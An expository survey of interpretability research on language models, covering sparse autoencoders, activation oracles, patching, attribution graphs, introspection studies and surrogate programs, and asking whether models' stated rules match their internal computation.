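A sparse autoencoder takes in one activation and gives out a short list of active features, each with a strength. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to break an activation *x* into features and rebuild it:

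*c = ReLU(Mx + b)* and *x̂ = Mᵀc*.

Each row of *M* is a feature, *c* holds the strengths, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises

*‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ|cᵢ|*.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Training needs no labels, so a feature can pick out something that nobody was looking for. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for this kind of discovery.

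The features have no names at first, so Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and describe what they had in common. A model then used the description to predict the feature's strength in other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, but "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so some descriptions are of no use for predicting a feature's strength. Even an accurate description may not state a rule. For example, knowing that a feature detects repeated numbers would not tell us whether the model removes the first copy or the last.

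An activation oracle takes in one or more activations together with a question in ordinary language, and gives out an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by giving a copy of the model further training. The question contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations to the copy's own activations at those tokens, after scaling them to the same size. They trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

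- questions about the instructions a model had received, such as what tone it should use
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting the words just before or after the place where the activations came from

The oracles could also answer questions unlike those they were trained on. Some of the models studied had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

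*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that in such tests an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text. This would be a serious problem for list puzzles, because the oracle could recover the examples, work out a rule from them and report it, even if the model under study had never used that rule.

A natural-language autoencoder turns one activation into a few paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes ordinary English as replacing the dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the autoencoder from two copies of the model. One copy writes a description of the activation, and the other, which has only the early layers,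 tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both first learn from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The first copy then gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, while the second learns to rebuild more accurately.

The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy always returns the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. The fraction rose from 0.3–0.4 after the summaries to 0.6–0.8 by the end. The descriptions can contain information that is missing from the model's output. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this with properties such as the native language of an essay's author.

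But the descriptions are rewarded for reconstruction, not truth, and they often include false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable.

Editing a description gives a stronger test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with the related words, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and pushed the model's activation along the difference between the two. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. The same method could be used on a list puzzle. If the description mentioned removing the last occurrence of each number, a researcher could change "last"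 to "first" and see whether the model's answer for [1, 2, 2, 1] changed from [1, 2] to [2, 1].

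## Tracing the computation and comparing it with the stated rule

Changing one activation and checking the answer, as in the rabbit and mouse experiment, tests only one point in a model's computation. To compare a stated rule with the whole computation, researchers need to know which parts of the network affect the answer and how those parts affect each other. They can learn this by making many such changes across the network and recording which ones change the output.

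### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one prompt into its run on a similar prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
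2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record how strongly it favours "Rome" over "Paris".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the saved one.

If the answer in the third run shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation carried enough information to change it. If nothing changes, the information is somewhere else or in several places. Repeating the third run for every layer and token shows where copying an activation changes the answer.

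The map depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that patching finds only the parts of the model that handle the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the Colosseum with another landmark finds the parts that handle landmarks, while translating the sentence into Italian finds those that track the language. For a list puzzle, we could compare examples that fit only `remove_last` with examples that fit only `keep_repeats`. Patching might show where the choice between the two rules takes effect, but it would miss any part that finds repeated numbers, because both rules need it.

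The direction of the swap also matters. Suppose a model normally gives the right answer, and an altered prompt makes it fail. A researcher can copy a working activation into the failing run to see whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, or copy a failing activation into the working run to see whether the original was necessary. If two parts, A and B, feed into the answer, the two tests on A give different results:

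| How the model uses A and B | Working A copied into the failing run | Failing A copied into the working run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Answer stays wrong | Answer breaks |
| Either is enough | Answer recovers | Answer survives |

Real networks contain both arrangements. When researchers disable some attention heads, other heads take over their job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head can look unimportant.

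An ordinary swap affects everything later in the network. Path patching limits the swap's direct effect to one chosen later part, which shows whether A acts on that part directly or through something in between.

### What separate swaps can miss

A researcher who has measured the effect of each part separately may want to add the effects together. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, explain why this can go wrong. Let *a* and *b* be the changes in the outputs of two heads, A and B, and suppose that changing A by *a* automatically changes B by *ma*, where *m* is a constant. Now add this term to any formula for the model's output:

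*a(b − ma)*.

The term is zero if the researcher patches only A, because then *b = ma*, and also if the researcher patches only B, because then *a* = 0. Patching the heads separately therefore cannot show whether the term belongs in the formula, although it could matter a lot when both heads change. The problem grows with the number of parts. For connections of this simple kind, a formula with powers up to three has 10 coefficients for two parts and 56 for five. Patching each part separately can determine at most 7 independent combinations of the 10 coefficients, and 16 of the 56.

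The remedy is to change A and then measure B's effect again. Kadu and colleagues did this for two heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that help the model predict who receives an object in a sentence about two people. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A replication on 24 new prompts also stayed within limits they had set in advance. Adding up the two heads' separate effects was reasonable in this case, but each new pair of heads needs its own check.

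### Tracing a rule learned from examples

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used path patching to study a rule that models have to pick up from examples. They called the task off-by-one addition:

```
Ordinary addition:    1+1=2   2+2=4   3+3=   ->  6
Off-by-one addition:  1+1=3   2+2=5   3+3=   ->  7
```

A person would state the rule as "add the two numbers, then add one". All six models in the study learned to do this to some degree and did better with more examples. The main experiments used Google's Gemma-2 9B, which got 86% of single-digit questions right after 16 examples.

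To measure each swap, the researchers used logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. If *D* is the logit of "6" minus the logit of "7", the share of the way that a swap moves the model back to ordinary addition is

*share = (D after swap − D off-by-one) / (D ordinary − D off-by-one)*.

Suppose *D* is 6 on the ordinary prompt, −2 on the off-by-one prompt and 0 after a swap. The swap has then removed (0 + 2)/(6 + 2), or 25%, of the difference between the two tasks. In Gemma, swapping the direct contribution of one head near the end of the network removed 27% of the difference.

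Starting from the answer and working backwards, Ye and colleagues found three groups of heads and proposed a role for each:

- **Previous-token heads** operate at the answers in the examples. By the equals sign in "1+1=", the model has already worked out 2, but the next token is 3. These heads record the mismatch.
- **Function-induction heads** operate at the final equals sign. They collect the recorded mismatches from the earlier answers and pass on the instruction to add one.
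- **Consolidation heads**, in the last two layers, combine this with other information to produce the answer.

The researchers then disabled the six function-induction heads by replacing their outputs with the ones they produced on ordinary prompts. Accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Disabling six random heads made little difference. The ordinary sum therefore doesn't depend on these heads, which fits the two steps in the stated rule.

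Another test used prompts with nothing to add, such as "2=2, 3=", where the model should answer 3. The researchers saved the outputs of nine heads (the six plus three weaker ones) from off-by-one prompts and inserted them into the model's run on these prompts. Together, the outputs pushed the model towards 4, but no single head added one. For an input *x*, one head raised the score of *x* + 1, one lowered the score of *x*, one lowered the score of *x* − 1, and one raised the scores of all digits above *x*. "Then add one" is a fair summary of their joint effect, though it would mislead anyone who expected a single part to do the addition.

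Ye and colleagues did not ask Gemma to state the rule, so we don't know whether its own version would have fitted as well. Their results on base-8 addition show how it might not have. In base 8, a column carries when it reaches eight, so 13 + 35 is 50 rather than 48, and 25 + 16 is 43 rather than 41. Gemma seemed to add in base 10 and then sometimes adjust the digits, using the same heads. It was right 93% of the time when no adjustment was needed, 16% when both digits needed adjusting, as in 13 + 35, and 14% when only the last digit did, as in 25 + 16. With the heads disabled, it gave the ordinary base-10 digits every time. If Gemma had said it was adding in base 8, it would have named the right task but misdescribed its method.

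The circuit, meaning the set of parts that researchers think produces a behaviour, is also incomplete. The search covered attention heads but not the other layers, and the heads it found did not fully reproduce the model's behaviour. The search also used prompts with only four examples, on which Gemma was right 33% of the time. Similar groups of heads appeared in three other models, although the evidence for the consolidation heads was weaker in one of them.

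### From swaps to attribution graphs

An attention head does many jobs, so a map of heads is coarse. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which break the computation for one prompt into much smaller pieces.

1. They train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The substitute produces nearly the same outputs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. (Sparse autoencoders use similar features, but to rebuild an activation instead of to replace a calculation.)
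2. They run the model on a prompt, put the substitute in place of the MLP layers, and keep the attention patterns from the original run. Wherever the features fall short, they add an error term to make up the difference.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer. These contributions are the arrows of the graph.
4. They remove features and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.
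5. They label the remaining features by reading texts in which each is active, and group those with similar roles.
6. They suppress a group in the original model and check whether the later features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

If feature *s* has strength *aₛ* and its connection to feature *t* has weight *wₛₜ*, the arrow between them has size *aₛwₛₜ*. The total input to *t* is the sum of its incoming arrows:

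*input to t = Σ aₛwₛₜ*.

The contributions add up this simply because the attention patterns are fixed.

A graph therefore describes the substitute, and only the last step tests that description on the model. The substitute gives exactly the same output as the model on the prompt studied, but this is no evidence that the features are right. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the error terms absorb whatever the features miss. When Ameisen and colleagues left out the error terms, their largest substitute for a small research model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

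Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features instead of error terms. The replacement score counts only influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt, while the completeness score gives partial credit for influence that can be traced part of the way. One representative graph scored 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness. A newer design in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) averaged 0.617 and 0.902 over 100 prompts, so even recent graphs leave much of the influence unexplained.

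Fixing the attention patterns also hides a step that matters for rule induction. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and the word "Aunt" later appears again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before it. In off-by-one addition, the heads that supplied the extra one took it from the earlier answers. An attribution graph could show this information arriving, but not how the model found it.

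### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Simple addition suits attribution graphs better, because there are no examples to search and researchers can check when a feature is active for every pair of two-digit numbers. In *Circuit Tracing* and its companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, works out 36 + 59. They found paths that run side by side:

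```
Rough size:  about 36, about 60    ->  sum is near 92
Last digit:  ends in 6, ends in 9  ->  sum ends in 5
Combined:                          ->  95
```

Neither path is enough alone. A sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum that ends in 5 could be 85 or 105. But 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. (The full graph also contains a path of medium precision.)

The last-digit path includes a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs such entries because a feature's input is a sum of contributions, one from each number. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its input is above zero in each case. The same four contributions also make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those inputs must be above zero too, and the feature would wrongly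 be active for a sum of 4 or 6. To avoid this, the network first detects particular pairs of digits and then combines the pairs that have the same result.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features in Claude. When they reversed "ends in 6", the last-digit path largely shut down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. The tens digit did not change, and the 8 is what 9 + 9 would give. Reversing "ends in 9" did not fit this pattern, because it gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92. Reversing the rough-size features suppressed the size path and did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate and that both affect the answer, even if the exact wrong answers are hard to predict.

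### The method Claude described

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the sum in one word and then asked how it got the answer. It described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation too and found the same features as before.

| Step that Claude described | What the researchers traced |
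|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | A feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9, which leads to "ends in 5" |
| Carry the 1 | No counterpart |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | A rough estimate that the sum is near 92 |

The description is partly right, since Claude did combine the last digits. But the graph does not contain a carried 1 or a separate sum of the tens digits, and the description leaves out the rough estimate.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how Claude learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add through weight adjustments that made its predictions more accurate, and nothing required these to produce the textbook method.

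This is one task in one model, and the graph covers only part of the computation. Suppressing the traced paths shows that they matter but doesn't rule out other mechanisms, so the error terms could include something like a carry. The researchers also chose their examples from the successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. We therefore can't infer from this case how often models misdescribe their methods. But it shows that an explanation can be sensible, correct about the task and consistent with the answer while misdescribing how the model got there.

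*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, which uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and times of day. Like Claude, the model runs several calculations side by side. Each is ambiguous alone, but together they determine the answer.

Claude described its method only after giving its answer, so the description could not have helped produce that answer. The result might be different if the model wrote out the carrying before it answered. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) sets up this situation with worked additions in which the researchers can change the digit carried into a column and keep the rest of the sum the same.

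### Preferences that a model learns from choices

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that a model's explanation of its own answer comes from a separate computation, which may never use the information behind the answer. Claude could describe carrying in addition because textbooks describe it. In a list puzzle, a model asked to state its rule can reread the examples and work out a new one. To test whether a report and a behaviour have the same source, researchers need a rule that the model can neither look up nor work out again from the prompt.

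Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found a way to create such rules. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute received a random weight *wᵢ* between −100 and 100. If *xᵢ* is an option's value for attribute *i*, adjusted to a common scale, its score is

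*U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅*,

and Macbeth picks the option with the higher score. With a weight of 30 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height, and the other attributes equal, he would prefer a small condo with low ceilings (0.4 and 0.2, for a score of 0) to a large one with high ceilings (0.8 and 0.9, for a score of −30).

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character. The weights never appeared in the training data. They then had the models make new choices and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

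In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The five weights are in effect a stated rule, since anyone can use them to calculate which option the rule selects. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people like in a condo explains very little of the correlation after training.

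After the researchers trained the models to give correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports about 100 new characters also became more accurate, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, even though the models had not been trained on those characters' choices.

These correlations don't show that the models consulted the weights they used to choose. Learning to choose like Macbeth might have taught a model, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth correctly. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this and take no position on whether the models were introspecting.

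### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with models whose internals they could examine, mainly Qwen3-32B. They left the original model unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to its layers. They trained the adapter only on choices, not on reports, and saved copies during training.

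| Training step | Choices: correlation with intended weights | Reports: correlation with weights behind the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model chose well but described its preferences badly. By step 3,000, its choices were slightly better and its descriptions were far better. Atkinson and colleagues use the second correlation as their test of faithfulness.

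To find where the adapter stored the preferences, the researchers removed its changes from successive layers. Performance fell to its halfway point five to six layers earlier for the later copy than for the early copy. They suspect the preferences must be in place early enough for the parts of the model that produce reports to use them.

The researchers tested this idea on the 40-layer Qwen3-14B. With an adapter on every layer, the model learned to choose but could not report accurately. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers left the correlation near zero or negative. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of two copies, because the researchers controlled where the model could store what it learned. They still don't know why the preferences moved to earlier layers in the larger model.

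### Do choices and reports share a cause?

A model that reports its preferences accurately could store them once and use them both to choose and to report, or it could store two copies that happen to agree. In the first case, the choices and reports have the same cause, so a change to the stored preferences should affect both. In the second, a change to one copy could leave the other as it was, and the report would become wrong.

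Atkinson and colleagues looked for shared parts in 32 pairs of models. In each pair, one model started from the early copy of Qwen3-32B and the other from the later copy, and both learned one new character's preferences from the same data through a small adapter. The researchers kept only pairs in which both models chose well (at least 0.9) but their reports had correlations below 0.3 for one model and above 0.9 for the other.

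They then estimated how much each part of the new adapter mattered for choosing and for reporting. Patching every part separately would take a very large number of runs, so they used attribution patching, which estimates many effects at once:

*estimated effect = change in the part's output × sensitivity of the result to that output*.

The sensitivity comes from the same kind of calculation that developers use to train networks. Because the sensitivity can change as the adapter takes effect, the researchers turned the adapter up from off to full strength in seven steps and averaged the estimates.

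This gave each model a list of scores for choosing, *c*, and another for reporting, *r*. The researchers compared the lists using cosine similarity:

*similarity = (c · r) / (‖c‖ ‖r‖)*.

Suppose an adapter has three parts, with scores of (4, 1, 0) for choosing. If its scores for reporting are (3, 2, 0), the similarity is 0.94, because both tasks depend mostly on the first part. If the reporting scores are (0, 1, 4) instead, the similarity is 0.06.

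The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for those with inaccurate ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36. The parts that mattered most for reporting were at layer 38 in both groups. The parts that mattered most for choosing were also at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The inaccurate reporters seem to have stored the preferences too late in the network for the reports to use.

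Attribution patching only estimates effects, so the researchers also ran a direct test. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched off all but the top few, and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Together with the similarity scores, this result makes a shared cause much more likely than two unrelated copies.

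The method doesn't need anyone to understand the reports. In principle, it could help check claims that nobody can compare with behaviour, such as a model's account of a rare situation. But it separates groups much better than individual models. The accurate reporters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so many overlapped with those of the inaccurate ones. A model that reports accurately but has a low score may have two copies that agree, or the estimate may be poor.

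Every accurate reporter also started from the later copy of Qwen3-32B, and every inaccurate one from the early copy. The extra training could have changed how the model uses an adapter in ways unrelated to reporting. Comparing 100 characters within the early copy avoids this problem. In that comparison, the correlation between similarity and accurate reporting was only 0.197 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375).

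Even high similarity would not guarantee a correct report, because a model could use the same stored preferences for both tasks and still report the numbers incorrectly. Some smaller Qwen models learned to choose well but reported weights that tended to run opposite to those behind their choices, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

The rules in this setting are also much simpler than most rules that people would want a model to explain. Every preference was a weighted sum of five attributes, and the researchers studied small adapters, not everything a model had learned. When they repeated part of the work on Google's Gemma-4, strong reports again appeared only in the larger model, and its preferences were again in early layers, but this time the reports did not lag behind the choices during training. Nobody has yet run the shared-parts test on a rule that a model infers from examples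 in its prompt. In that case, the model might store the rule once and use it for both the answer and the statement, or it might go back to the examples each time.

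## Programs and rules that describe parts of a model

In most of the experiments so far, a model saw examples from a puzzle and wrote a rule for it. Researchers can also treat the network itself as the puzzle. They record its inputs and outputs, or the activations of one of its parts, and look for a simpler rule or program, called a surrogate, that reproduces what they recorded.

A good surrogate copies the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that existing methods for learning decision trees or rule lists can produce such a surrogate with only one change, replacing the correct labels in their data with the model's outputs.

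### Fidelity and what it can hide

The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the model. If *f* is the model, *g* the surrogate and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the test inputs,

*fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]*.

Suppose a shop uses a model to approve or reject refund requests, and an auditor finds this surrogate:

```
def approve(amount, language):
    return amount < 100
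```

The auditor tests it on 1,000 requests.

| Requests | Number | Model | Surrogate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 920 | Approves those under $100 | Approves those under $100 | 100% |
| Spanish, under $100 | 50 | Rejects | Approves | 0% |
| Spanish, $100 or more | 30 | Rejects | Rejects | 100% |

The fidelity is 95%, but anyone who relied on the surrogate would conclude that language makes no difference, even though the model rejects every request in Spanish. Fifty errors scattered at random would have produced the same score. The score also depends on the test set. If four-fifths of the requests were in Spanish, with the same mix of amounts, fidelity would drop to 50%.

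High fidelity can also come from one answer being very common. If a model rejects 95% of requests, a surrogate that rejects everything scores 95%. Some studies therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If both say yes to *a* inputs, both say no to *d*, only the surrogate says yes to *b* and only the model says yes to *c*,

*MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))*.

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores about 0. A surrogate that always gives the same answer also scores 0 by convention.

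Two systems can also give the same answers for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested when an open language model can stand in for a closed one. The study removed pieces of the input to see which pieces affected the answers of eleven models. Overall, the models agreed much more on the answers than on which pieces mattered. The gap narrowed when the comparison accounted for the correct answer, so the models probably agreed on answers partly because they were often right.

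### Recovering a rule by querying

Researchers were extracting rules from neural networks long before language models existed. Several early methods searched through possible rules for ones that described the network. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994), Craven and Shavlik instead treated the task as learning from examples, which has the advantage that the network can label any input a researcher makes up. Their method could find rules that require all of their conditions to hold, and rules that require at least *M* of *N*. Their 1995 paper, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced Trepan, which queries a network to build a decision tree, a flowchart of simple questions. The trees were readable and accurate, and agreed closely with the networks.

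The same idea works on a language model if its inputs have a few clear properties. In a small example from *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, Tey and Jiang asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy various houses, then had a code-writing model find a program that fits the answers. The program recommends a house if it costs less than 150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 from a school. It matched 87% of Gemini's answers on other houses, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often Gemini said no. The school condition also seems backwards, since many buyers would want a school nearby. The condition could reflect a quirk of Gemini or of the sample, and asking about the same house at several distances would help show which.

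Nobody knows Gemini's true rule for houses, if it has one. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) therefore tests whether planted rules can be recovered. Five GPT and Llama models each rated thousands of topics in health, climate and gender equality on 11 properties, such as how common they are and how positively people discuss them. Each model then explained the topics, and a separate program added an instruction to the prompt when a topic's ratings met a certain condition. For example, the program asked for several paragraphs if the model had rated a topic as uncommon and discussed at least moderately positively.

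Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, uses only the ratings and some measurements of the answers, such as their length. It estimates which properties matter most, builds decision trees that favour those properties, turns the branches into candidate rules, and keeps the rules that best predict the measurements. On average, it ranked the exact planted rule first in 57% of cases, compared with 31% for an older method, RuleFit. But when Sovrano checked only whether the top rule picked out the right topics, the two methods were almost equal, with median MCCs of 0.76 and 0.75.

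RuleSHAP also returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, far too many for an auditor to read closely. A separate program decided when to add the instruction, so the condition RuleSHAP recovered was never inside the network. The experiment shows that the method can find a simple rule in a model's behaviour, but it does not show that models' own behaviour follows simple rules.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained rules into the weights of 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B. Each copy was trained to make a decision, such as whether to buy a car, by following a random decision tree. Each input had ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, but a tree used only one to four of them. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule in words based on a copy's decisions on ten random inputs, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to 90 more. The table shows how often the rule predicted the copy's decision,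 for copies that were not trained to explain themselves.

| Fields in the tree | From ten decisions (%) | With a reading of the network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 96.6 |
| 2 | 83.9 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 70.9 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 60.8 |

With four fields, the rules were hardly better than guessing. Ten decisions cannot identify such a tree, because it has 16 end points and at least six go unseen. The second column adds an estimate of how strongly each field affected the decision inside the network. This mainly helped GPT-5.1 name the right fields, but it still had to guess the cut-off values. Readings from sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit, even though these rules are much simpler than most of what a language model does.

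Neural networks may also be harder to imitate than other models. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model queried 32 models that predict patients' outcomes and wrote a surrogate to imitate each one. The surrogates were least accurate for the neural networks, although the researchers had expected decision trees to be the hardest.

### Programs for attention heads

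Querying a whole model does not show which part of it produces a behaviour. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked for programs that describe single attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. In models that predict the next word, these are the token itself and the ones before it. If *Aᵢⱼ* is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and *vⱼ* is the information the head takes from token *j*, the head's output at token *i* is

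*yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ*.

The table of weights *A* is the head's attention pattern. For "Lily fed Tom", it might be:

| | Lily | fed | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lily** | 1 | – | – |
| **fed** | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| **Tom** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

This head draws mostly on the previous token, and a short program can imitate it:

```
def attention(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    A[0, 0] = 1
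    for i in range(1, n):
        A[i, i-1] = 1      # all weight on the previous token
    return A
```

Hayes and colleagues obtained programs like this in five steps.

1. They ran the model on simple children's stories and recorded each head's attention patterns.
2. They summarised the patterns as text and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the sentence alone.
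3. They ran the function, showed Claude its best and worst predictions, and asked for one revision.
4. They kept whichever version did better on stories they had held back.
5. They tried all the programs on every head and chose the best fit.

To compare a real pattern *A* with a predicted pattern *Â*, they used

*overlap = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)*.

For the example above, the smaller values add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.6 and the larger ones to 3.4, so the overlap is 76%. The overlap is usually lower than the share of the weight that the program puts in the right places. Every row adds up to 1, so if that share is *s*, the overlap is *s*/(2 − *s*). An overlap of 70% means that about 82% of the weight is in the right places.

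The paper's abstract reports that fewer than 1,000 programs reproduced the patterns with a median overlap of up to 70%. The main text gives a total of 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and average overlaps of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, though an appendix puts the first two at 61% and 67%. On either set of figures, the programs easily beat random and uniform patterns, but these are weak baselines because many heads put most of their weight on the first token, and a program can reproduce that in a line or two.

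For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. In TinyLlama, choosing from the whole collection raised the average overlap from 28% to 67%. A head's program may therefore be a general template that happens to fit it well.

### Replacing a head with its program

Overlap treats every weight alike, but a small weight on one important word may matter more to the model than a large weight on the first token. To find out whether a program's errors matter, Hayes and colleagues put its pattern into the running model in place of the head's own. They replaced the heads with the highest overlap first and measured the effect on perplexity:

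*perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token of a text before seeing it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, for example from 10 to 11.6. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% after only 5% to 10% of the heads, so the choice of pattern clearly matters.

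A replacement may also be harmless because the head was doing very little. To check this, Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads instead of replacing them. Deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama the two had the same effect until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced. But GPT-2 did almost as well with the heads deleted instead, until about half were gone, and so did TinyLlama until about a third were gone.

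Hayes and colleagues conclude that their programs can almost completely capture what 30% to 40% of heads do. The deletion results show that this conclusion is too strong. If the model does equally well without a head, replacing it with a program can't show that the program captures the head's role. The best evidence for the programs comes from heads where deletion harms the model much more than replacement does.

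The programs also describe only part of what a head does. They supply the weights *A*, but the information *v* that the head passes on still comes from the network. And they work from the text, sometimes using grammar software, whereas a head works from activations that earlier layers have computed. So a program that finds a verb's subject may predict a head's pattern well without explaining how the network recognises subjects.

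### Rules read from the weights

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, came closer to that question by deriving rules from the network's weights. They used sparse autoencoders to break the input and output of each attention head in GPT-2 small into features. For each output feature, they calculated which pairs of input features make the head attend to a token and activate the output feature. They describe three kinds of rule:

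- **Skip-gram rules** activate a feature when one thing follows another, with anything in between. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- **Absence rules** suppress a feature that would otherwise be active. If the city is Montreal, "English" becomes less likely.
- **Counting rules** depend on how often something appears. One feature tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

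About 100 skip-gram rules per feature were enough to describe most features well, though that is a lot to read. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all. The rules fitted worse in later layers.

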